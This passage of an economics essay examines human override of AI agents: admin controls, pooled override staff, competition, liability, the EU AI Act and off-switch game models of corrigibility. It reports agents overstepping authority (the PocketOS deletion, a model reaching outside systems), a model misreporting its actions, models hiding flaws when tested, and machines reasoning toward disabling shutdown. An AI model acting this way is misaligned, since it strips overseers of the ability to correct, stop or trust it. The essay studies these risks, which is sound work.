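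Anthropic's business plans are similar. Firms on the Team plan can control what each employee can access, according to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*. The Enterprise plan adds audit logs and a way to search records of how people have used Claude, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. On either plan, administrators can set rules for Claude Code from a central console, such as turning off the mode that bypasses permission checks. These rules take precedence over a developer's own settings.

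OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes comparable controls for Codex, its coding agent. Administrators can forbid the setting under which Codex never asks for approval, or make it ask before running certain commands. They can also require automated review, which gives the organisation more control but takes manual approval away from the developer.

| Product | What administrators can do | Price |
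|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365, basic | Approve, block or delete agents | Included with a Microsoft cloud subscription |
| Microsoft Agent 365, paid | Restrict agents' tools; detect and block threats | $15 per user per month, on top of a qualifying licence |
| Claude Team | Set Claude Code's rules from a central console | $25 per user per month, or $20 with annual billing |
| Claude Enterprise | The same, with audit logs and searchable records | $20 per user per month, plus all usage |
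| OpenAI Codex, on business plans | Require approval or automated review | Part of the plan |

Tech.co's *What Is Claude for Business* is the source for the price of a Claude Enterprise seat. Enterprise and Team seats cost about the same, but the Enterprise plan can cost far more because Anthropic bills Enterprise customers separately for all usage, while a Team seat includes some.

These prices don't show what buyers would pay for override, because each plan includes many other things, but they suggest that software is a small part of the standby cost. At $60 an hour, $15 pays for 15 minutes of an engineer's time. A firm with 500 licensed users would pay Microsoft $90,000 a year, while keeping one engineer on duty around the clock would cost about $526,000. Microsoft also sets no fixed limit on how many agents one licensed person can oversee.

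A vendor that reserves some controls for business plans can charge more to the firms that value those controls most, such as banks that must show records to auditors. But a small company may have more to lose from a single mistake. PocketOS, for example, could have lost its whole business, and a free undo would have helped it more than an audit log.

A separate monitoring firm could be more independent than the vendor, since it earns nothing from letting agents run for longer. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* advertises a service that designs security rules for both Claude Code and Codex. But an outside firm can control only what the vendor lets it control. The vendor could also copy the firm's best features and include them at no extra charge. Anthropic has stopped charging most Claude Code customers for the extra computing that its own automated check uses.

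### Sharing a team of people

Staff are the main cost of providing override, so suppliers can save the most by sharing them among firms. Suppose each firm's agents need urgent help once every ten hours on average, and each request takes a person 15 minutes. A firm that wants immediate help from its own staff has to keep someone on duty who is idle 97.5 per cent of the time. A team shared by many firms would be idle less often, because it could handle requests from one firm while others didn't need help.

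Call centres use a formula called Erlang C to work out how many people they need. The table applies it to firms that want no more than 3 per cent of requests to wait. It assumes that requests arrive independently, that anyone on the team can handle any of them, and that each person costs $60 an hour.

| Firms sharing the team | People on duty | Share of time they are busy | Cost per firm per hour |
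|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | $60.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 12.5% | $12.00 |
| 100 | 7 | 36% | $4.20 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 69% | $2.16 |

A firm that shares an override team with 99 others pays 7 per cent of what it would pay alone. This gives large suppliers an advantage, but most of the saving comes from the first hundred customers, so the market might support several competing teams. A very large company could also pool requests from its own departments and wouldn't need an outside supplier.

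Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) concluded in *Beyond Safety Drivers* that driverless-car technology was already good enough for remote teams to be much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. In the system they modelled, a car that expects trouble sends several versions of what might happen next to different people at once. Sending more versions makes the car safer but occupies more people at the same moment, so the team needs more spare staff.

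Pooling is harder for AI agents than for cars. Workers who advise cars about blocked lanes can usually switch from one car to another, but someone who can repair a hospital's records may know nothing about a bank's. If the 1,000 firms in the example came from ten industries that each needed its own specialists, they would need ten teams of seven, or 70 people rather than 36. The firms would also have to give outsiders access to their systems, which creates a new security risk.

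Suppliers can save more by hiring where wages are lower. Half of Waymo's remote assistance staff work overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Messages between those staff and the cars take about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. The delay hardly matters when staff are advising a stopped car, but it could matter a great deal if they had to take over a moving one.

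### When everyone needs help at once

Shared teams work well only if their customers' problems happen at different times. AI agents often run on the same few models, so a faulty update could affect many firms on the same morning. Suppose it caused 200 of the 1,000 firms in the example to ask for help at once. Ordinary requests keep 25 of the 36 staff busy, so the other 11 would need about four and a half hours to clear the extra ones. A firm with its own engineer on duty would probably get help immediately.

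Waymo had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

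*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used the call-centre formula to estimate that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. Those operators could not cope with a national emergency in which 147,000 vehicles needed help at the same time.

A supplier can prepare for such days by hiring more people or by making the system send fewer requests for help. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and it said it would now give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. The change is sensible if the cars handle junctions well where the traffic lights are out, but it also shows how a shortage of people can push a supplier towards more autonomy even when customers have not asked for it.

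### Why firms may drop review they would rather keep

A firm that keeps human review may lose business to one that doesn't. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users who adopted auto mode made 25 per cent more code changes. If auto mode caused the whole increase, eight developers using it would produce as much as ten who approved each action. At $60 an hour, the firm with ten developers would pay about $240,000 more a year for the same output.

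The real gap is probably smaller, because users chose the mode themselves, but even a 5 per cent gap could worry a firm with low profit margins.

Competition can lead every firm to drop review even if they would all prefer to keep it. Suppose two rivals each make $10 million a year while they review their agents' work. A firm that drops review takes $4 million in profit from a rival that keeps it, but loses $2 million to errors that reviewers would have caught.

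| One firm's yearly profit | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | $10 million | $6 million |
| Firm drops review | $12 million | $8 million |

Each firm makes $2 million more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. So both drop it and make $8 million each, but they would have made $10 million each if both had kept it.

If the errors cost each firm more than $4 million, however, both would keep review without any agreement. Some customers may pay extra for work that a person has checked, which would let a careful firm charge more instead of matching its rival's speed. Customers also benefit from faster, cheaper work, so the firms' loss isn't necessarily a loss to everyone. When reviewers catch as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did, competition may remove a check that was doing little good.

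Competition probably adds to the pressure on vendors to stop asking for manual approval by default. OpenAI reports in *Running Codex safely* that it uses automated review for its own work with Codex. A vendor that kept asking would risk looking slow beside Anthropic and OpenAI, even if some of its customers liked being asked.

### Harms that fall on other people

A buyer pays for an override mainly to protect itself. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, according to SFCTA. The people waiting for that ambulance were not Waymo's customers and had no say in how many remote staff the company employed.

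The formula for the value of an override shows how this leads firms to buy too little. Suppose the agent that updates customer accounts makes a harmful change once in 5,000 actions. Each harmful change costs the firm $5,000, and the firm loses $1.60 per action by reviewing every one. If each harmful change also costs the firm's customers $15,000, review prevents $2.40 of harm per action to the firm and its customers combined. The reviewer costs $2.00 per action, and the good work she stops by mistake costs another $0.20, so together they gain $0.20 per action from review. The firm would still drop it, because three-quarters of the benefit goes to the customers.

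Customers who know about the risk can demand protection in their contracts or go elsewhere, but strangers can't. Harm to strangers is therefore the stronger reason for a government to step in.

But more human involvement doesn't always protect outsiders. Waymo's cars caused some of the congestion by waiting for a person to answer. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move one car before they could free the next. Staff who handle each car separately may not be able to clear them in the right order. How the cars behave when there are too few staff matters as much as the number of staff.

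Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The United States has no federal standards for remote help. A useful standard might require a company to show how it would cope if a third of its cars needed help in the same hour, and to keep stopped cars out of traffic lanes.

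### Who should have the right to intervene?

Who can stop an agent also affects how much others invest in it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines who decides whether an AI agent may use a person's online platform account on her behalf. Its model is about permission to use the account, but a platform that can refuse agents can also cut them off later, so the same reasoning applies to some overrides.

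In the model, the user sets up her work around the agent, the agent's developer adapts it to the platform, and the platform invests in things like security. The three bargain over the gains only after making these investments. Under platform control, the platform can block the agent if bargaining fails, so the user and developer gain nothing from working together. Under user control, the user and developer can carry on without the platform's cooperation, though less effectively.

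Zhang and Xu divide the gains with the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party what it adds, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose user control would let the user and developer earn $6 together without the platform's cooperation. Each of them would then get $1 more than under platform control, and the platform would get $2 less. They would also each get a sixth of anything they add to that $6, so they would have more reason to invest. Under platform control, they would fear what economists call hold-up, where the platform demands a larger share once they have spent the money.

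An agent under the user's control can harm the platform and other people. Its developer bears only part of that harm, so the developer spends too little on safety. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation, in which the platform must admit agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest.

| Who controls access | Developer's investment | Total benefit, after costs |
|---|---|---|
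| Platform | 1.01 | 8.78 |
| User | 1.08 | 8.99 |
| User, if the agent meets the standard | 1.96 | 9.86 |
| Best possible outcome | 1.89 | 10.90 |

These numbers come from an illustrative simulation and have no natural unit. User control alone raised the developer's investment by only 7 per cent. Certification raised it far more, but did so by requiring more investment than the developer would have chosen, so it might need a subsidy. The model also makes no distinction between spending on safety and spending on better performance, so a developer that pays for better logs automatically gets a more capable agent. This makes certification look better than it might be in practice.

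Even so, hold-up is a good reason to care about who holds an override. When the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, firms that had built their work around those models lost access. If firms expect this to happen again, they will invest less in using such models or pay for a second supplier. Buyers don't have this worry about their own stop button, because they decide when to press it.

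The buyer should not have the only override, because outsiders still need protection if the buyer refuses to stop a harmful agent. Zhang and Xu suggest letting platforms suspend an agent in an emergency, but only for a limited time and with recorded reasons, and letting its developer appeal. If vendors and governments had override powers with similar limits, they could stop dangerous agents, and firms could be more confident that they won't lose access without good reason.

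### Making firms pay for the harm

If firms had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, they would have as much reason to prevent harm to strangers as to prevent harm to themselves. In the account example, a firm that owed its customers the full $15,000 would choose to review every action. Liability would also ease the competitive problem, because a firm that dropped review would pay more when its agents made mistakes.

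Under American negligence law, a firm that harms someone usually has to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often use the Learned Hand formula, which counts a firm as negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to human oversight of AI.

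When a precaution works only some of the time, a court applying the formula should compare the precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent, so the court needs to know how much harm reviewers catch. Suppose one account update in 500 is harmful and costs $5,000, so the expected loss is $10 an action. A $2 review would be worth buying if it caught every harmful action. If reviewers catch only 13.6 per cent of them, as in Anthropic's experiment, the review prevents just $1.36 of that loss, which is less than it costs.

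Htin expects insurers to encourage precautions by charging less to firms that take them. Insurers also see claims from many firms, so they can learn about failures that any one firm would rarely meet. In principle, an insurer could offer a discount only to firms whose reviewers catch a certain share of planted errors, which would be much better than a discount for merely employing reviewers. But Htin doesn't name an insurer that prices human review this way, and an insurer would need to see many losses before it could set the discount accurately.

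Liability is also an imperfect substitute for buyers' demand. Victims may not know that an AI agent caused their loss, or may find it hard to prove. A small firm may go bankrupt before paying for a large accident. And the law may hold the wrong party responsible, since a vendor can often fix a fault far more cheaply than thousands of customers can watch for it. Htin proposes that courts presume a developer negligent when its AI causes unexplained harm, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised safety standard.

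### Oversight by law, and the people who take the blame

A law can require human oversight even if nobody wants to pay for it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Because every firm that sells such a system in the EU must follow the same rule, a firm that provides for oversight has less to fear from rivals that would otherwise skip it. In the example of the two competitors, a ban on dropping review would leave both with $10 million.

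Firms will not face this duty until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, firms in Europe will decide how much oversight to buy based mainly on their own losses, their customers' demands and existing liability law. Many agents will also fall outside the rules. For example, a coding agent at a company like PocketOS probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

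A serious objection to such laws is that the required reviewer may be there only to take the blame. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge". In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show and was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

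Social workers who use software to assess families can face blame for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, but also for discrimination if they follow it and its advice is discriminatory.

A firm can save money by employing a human reviewer even if she never catches a mistake. Suppose one in 5,000 account updates is harmful and the firm expects to pay $5,000 in damages each time, an average of $1 per update. One engineer on call for all the agents costs five cents per update. If her presence alone reduced the damages by a tenth, the firm would save ten cents per update, twice what it spends on her. Demand for human review could therefore stay high even if the review did nothing for safety.

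Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and interrupt it. Developers must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Htin would go further and treat a firm as negligent if it gave a reviewer a job that people can't do well, or trained her only on how the system behaves when it works. In some cases the firm would have to slow decisions down, for example by making a judge record her own reasoning before she sees the software's risk score.

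Regulators could test whether oversight works by requiring firms to measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch. Firms may be reluctant to do this voluntarily, because a low score would become evidence against them after an accident. A law could reduce that reluctance by protecting firms that report a low score and promptly fix the problem, while holding firms that do nothing fully liable.

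## Does demand for override reward AI that accepts correction?

Even a reviewer who catches every planted error can prevent harm only if the system stops when she tells it to. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) define a corrigible system as one that lets people modify it or turn it off to prevent harmful behaviour. A firm that pays for an override therefore also has a reason to want a corrigible model. Developers might train for corrigibility because customers will pay for it, but only if customers can tell which models have it.

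### Why a machine might resist being stopped

A machine without a survival instinct can still resist being switched off, because it can't complete its task once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot scores one point if it delivers a cup of coffee and nothing if it doesn't, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling its switch before it sets out raises its chance of success from 95 to 100 per cent. Doing so would also improve its chance of completing almost any other errand.

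The robot could be given points for being switched off, but the number is hard to get right. With too few points it would still disable the switch, and with too many it would switch itself off and never fetch the coffee. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a reward that would make a machine accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best they could do was make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

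Language models learn from text and many kinds of feedback, so the coffee robot is a crude picture of them. But developers take the risk seriously. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to checking whether its most advanced models could undermine human control so much that nobody could reliably direct, modify or shut them down.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which is to build machines that are unsure what people want. In their game, a machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U may be negative. The machine's only aim is to do what is best for her, but she knows U and it doesn't. It has three choices:

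- It can act at once and bypass her.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Without her help, the machine would choose whichever is better on average, acting or switching itself off. That is worth max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over everything U might be. If it waits and she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The machine's gain from leaving the choice to her is therefore

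**E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)**

The machine's gain from letting a person switch it off is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action. The machine leaves its off switch alone because the switch helps it achieve its objective. The gain has the same form as Arrow and Fisher's option value, with the person's decision in place of information that arrives later.

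Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1.

| Who decides | From good actions | From harmful actions | Average | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine acts alone | 9.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 | – |
| A person who never errs | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | +4.0 |
| A person who errs 20% of the time | 7.2 | −0.8 | 6.4 | +1.4 |
| A person who errs 40% of the time | 5.4 | −1.6 | 3.8 | −1.2 |

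The machine should wait for a person who errs less than about 31 per cent of the time and act alone otherwise. These gains match those from the override formula when the standby cost is zero, because both equal the harm prevented minus the good work lost. A machine that shared its owner's aims and judged the odds correctly would therefore accept an override whenever the override was worth having, ignoring the standby cost.

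### Overconfident machines and fallible people

The machine may misjudge the odds. Suppose the action has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, but the machine estimates 2 per cent. It then calculates that waiting for a person who errs 20 per cent of the time would lose 1.3, so it acts alone. At the true odds, waiting for her decision would have gained 1.4. If the machine estimated no chance of harm, it would wait only for someone who never made a mistake.

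The value of human override also depends on which mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of their model and the numbers above, she wrongly stops 27 per cent of good actions but lets through only 2 per cent of harmful ones. She errs about 24 per cent of the time and adds 1.5, nearly twice what she would add if her errors were spread evenly. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. At that rate, a person would add at most 0.5, and she would do more harm than good if she also stopped more than 6 per cent of good actions.

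Some people shouldn't be able to switch a machine off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch". That restriction is sensible for toddlers, but it reveals a weakness in this approach to corrigibility. The machine defers only as long as it rates the person's judgement highly enough, and a machine far more capable than its owners might come to rate the judgement of all of them as low as a toddler's.

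*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the machine learns what the person wants. She first sends it a set of her choices, for example which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The machine estimates her tastes from these and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. If she sometimes chooses wrongly, a machine that has no doubt about her tastes never defers. Even a machine in doubt may not defer if her judgement is too poor.

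In 1,000 simulations, a machine that kept only its best guess about a person's tastes never deferred to that person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid systems that don't keep track of their own uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens when asking a person reduces the payoff. A machine that has no doubts then never defers, even to a person who is always right, and an uncertain one defers only when the answer is worth more than the loss from asking. In the example above, if asking reduced the payoff by 5, it would not be worthwhile even with a perfect person. They therefore advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a machine for consulting them. Customers may penalise it anyway, since many Claude Code users turned off permission prompts. A developer that trains its model on such reactions could teach it to ask less often than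 it should.

In real products, an AI can act without asking and still leave the switch working. A coding agent in auto mode runs most commands without asking, but its user can still interrupt it. Both papers treat acting without asking as if it were the same as disabling the switch. A machine with good reason not to ask for approval need not resist being stopped, so these results give more cause to worry about whether AI will ask for approval than about whether it will allow interruption.

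### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and show that a machine may then do better by sometimes bypassing the person, even if that person reasons perfectly.

In one of their examples, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has code that works on only one of them. Only she knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code needs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

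| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. This yields 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The older code can do little damage, and running it at once gains the 3 on version 1.0 that the human would have refused.

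If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always ask and they would earn 2. Complete communication would therefore remove the reason to bypass her. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, partial measures such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a short message make the machine defer less under the best policy.

An agent that has read ten thousand files has a lot of information that its supervisor lacks, and it can't fit all of it in a permission prompt. Some customers may still prefer an agent that always asks permission. In the example, they would give up 0.75 of a possible 1.75, but they would no longer depend on the agent's judgement about when to bypass them.

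All these models also assume that the machine's goal is to do what is best for the person. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, and a developer has to spend money even to come close.

### What a model that stops is worth to a customer

Suppose the agent that updates customer accounts finds a way around one in ten of its reviewer's refusals. When one action in 500 is harmful, review prevents an average of $6.00 of harm per action, so these workarounds would cost the firm 60 cents per action. The firm should be willing to pay up to 60 cents more per action, nearly a third of what it spends on the reviewer, for a model that always stopped when refused.

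Customers also want agents to stay within their authority when nobody is watching. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a key that nobody had given it for that purpose. The commercial argument for corrigibility is that a developer whose models are known for exceeding their authority could lose business. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that "people do not use technology they do not trust".

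Microsoft has gone further than most companies in promising human control over AI. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft from September 2026, describes how the company wants its future models to behave. Its overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI, and it forbids models to try to evade human oversight (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

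Microsoft's draft is weak evidence that customers are paying for corrigibility. The company was not yet using the draft in training, and planned to revise it after a public consultation and apply it to models from 2027. Microsoft explained its urgency by citing recent hacking campaigns by AI agents, which could worry governments as much as customers. It also sells software for controlling agents, so it gains when buyers care about control.

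OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is better evidence, because the company gave up a planned launch. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to power ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex from October 2026, but on 28 September OpenAI said it would hold the model back. The model had done worse than its predecessor on one test of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

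NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence because an agent that gives up at every obstacle saves them little time. But the same persistence can lead an agent to look for ways around a restriction. A developer that trains for persistence may therefore get more unauthorised behaviour, and customers notice the extra finished work sooner than the extra risk.

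OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure over how people could abuse their models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, and the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Fear of regulators, lawsuits or a serious accident could explain the decision without customer demand.

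### What customers can't see

Customers mostly see how a model responds to being interrupted in ordinary work. A firm that stops its agents 20 times a working day does so about 5,000 times a year. If a model ignored one stop in 100,000, the firm would wait 20 years, on average, to see it happen.

An agent's obedience in ordinary interruptions, however many, is also a poor guide to the rare cases when it is halfway through a valuable task and has strong grounds to think its supervisor is mistaken. In the off-switch game, a machine bypasses people when it is confident in its plan and thinks they are likely to be wrong. Claude Code's users often interrupted to correct the agent or give it information it lacked, when it had little reason to carry on.

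Developers can see much more than any one customer. A vendor whose customers make ten million interruptions a year could find about 100 cases of the same fault. It can also set up dangerous situations deliberately, and OpenAI discovered GPT-6.1 Astra's problems in its own tests. News of a single disaster can reach every buyer, as it did after the PocketOS deletion, so reputation gives developers some reason to prevent failures that most customers will never experience. But a developer that needs revenue this quarter may discount a disaster that is unlikely to happen before next year.

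A model may also only look compliant. Training rewards behaviour that developers can observe, so a model could learn to stop during tests and act differently elsewhere. Garber and colleagues cite work by Lang and others showing that when human raters can't see everything, training on their ratings can produce a system that hides flaws in its work. The test of whether GPT-6.1 Astra reported its own actions accurately matters for this reason. If an agent leaves its unauthorised actions out of its reports, its customers may keep recommending it.

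Outside testers could help, particularly if developers didn't know the tests in advance. Suleyman told Fortune that coordination between AI companies would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). Such disclosure would be a start, but a model's capability is easier to measure than whether it behaves the same when nothing indicates that it is being tested.

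Customers can also protect themselves with controls outside the model, such as narrow access tokens, which work whether or not the agent is inclined to obey. These controls weaken the commercial case for corrigibility, because a firm that trusts its tokens and backups has less reason to pay extra for a better-behaved model.

### Obedient to whom?

A customer who pays for an obedient agent usually wants it to obey her, but may not want it to obey an auditor, a regulator or the developer. A fraudster, for example, would pay a good deal for an agent that did whatever he asked and then deleted the records.

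In the off-switch game, the machine accepts being switched off because it learns something about what the person wants from her decision. Suppose instead that the machine serves only a customer, and a regulator stops one action in ten for reasons unrelated to the customer's interests. In the worked example, the machine's average payoff falls from 5 to 4.5, and it learns nothing useful from being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human decision with a random event such as a lightning strike, and for this machine the regulator's decision is like the random event. A machine could therefore be perfectly corrigible towards its customer and still have an incentive to avoid outside oversight.

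Microsoft's draft deals with this by ranking some rules above the customer's wishes. Its models may not help with weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations, whoever asks. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), written for a company that sells AI training courses, points out that the code covers only Microsoft's own models, not the other developers' models that Microsoft hosts. A customer who disliked the rules could therefore choose another model from the same cloud service.

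Many business customers gain from limits on an agent's obedience. A bank wants an agent that refuses an employee's order to hide a transaction, and it wants its suppliers' agents to refuse too. It will pay for the first because the agent is its own, but it can get the second only through its contracts. When the benefit goes to strangers, as with the ambulance that Waymo's cars delayed, customers have little reason to pay. OpenAI says it will push for compatible international approaches to preserving human control and to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. If it expected its customers to reward these things enough, it would have less need to ask governments for them.

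### Will the demand last?

As models become more reliable, customers have less to gain from corrigibility. When only one account update in 5,000 is harmful, the firm can no longer justify reviewing every action and might switch to an engineer on call who catches a quarter of the harmful ones. If the agent ignored one in ten of her commands, that would then cost the firm 2.5 cents per action, down from 60 cents.

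In the off-switch game, the machine's reason to defer to its supervisor weakens at the same time. If it learns from its good record that its actions are rarely harmful, it gains less by waiting, and deferring to a fallible supervisor soon does more harm than good. Customers could stop checking whether their agents accept correction just as the agents became less likely to accept it. That would be fine if the agents really were that reliable, but dangerous if their good record came only from easy cases.

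Demand for override may persist even as agents become more trusted. Claude Code's most experienced users interrupted it more often than beginners did, so trust in an agent doesn't necessarily remove the wish to redirect it. Firms may also give reliable agents more important work, which makes a disobeyed command more harmful. A developer usually trains one model for many customers, so if banks and hospitals insist on a model that stops, hobbyists who don't care about this will get the same model, because training a separate, less obedient version would cost extra. This helps only if customers like the banks and hospitals bring in enough revenue to influence the developer, and only for the faults they know how to check for.

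### Would a model that mattered be harder to stop?

Developers who want AI that accepts correction disagree about how to train it. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it isn't sure whether Claude's interests count morally. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that this in effect trains Claude to believe it may be conscious and have rights. He writes that controlling a very capable system that believed this "may well be impossible". Anthropic considers the question of Claude's moral status open enough to warrant caution, and it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

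Suppose the machine in the worked example counted each shutdown as a loss to itself, in addition to what the person gains or loses. If the person never erred, the machine would still wait for her decision unless it put that loss above 40, which is as bad as the harmful action. If she erred 20 per cent of the time, a loss of about 5.4 would be enough to make it act alone, because she would switch it off much more often, usually by mistake. So Suleyman's worry is somewhat justified where supervisors are unreliable.

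A model that has learned its moral status is uncertain does not necessarily put any weight on avoiding shutdown, and a developer can still teach it to accept shutdown. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models on different statements about their moral status and comparing how often each resists correction.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give up decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any human). The news site Axios covered the argument on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Mills relied on people familiar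 with the company's internal discussions.

Supporters of handing control to AI draw an analogy with driverless cars. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

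His rivals had already emphasised human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier in the month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that people in AI safety circles very commonly expect a handover, though not all of them think it would be good. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI, but he also supports enhancing human brains with technology so that people can keep up.

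On the day of the Axios report, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed in surrendering human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but said that giving it more autonomy in particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, would often save lives. He added that it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

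Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

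Those remarks are compatible with his reply if "turning over" life-critical cases means letting AI carry out particular tasks. A country can let driverless cars run with nobody at the wheel and still keep the power to ban them. Wang and Altman were talking about society and the future, and the remarks Axios quoted don't rule out that kind of automation. OpenAI uses automated review in place of much human approval for its coding agent. The leaders may therefore disagree less about products than their statements suggest. All of them also had commercial reasons to reassure the public, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before.

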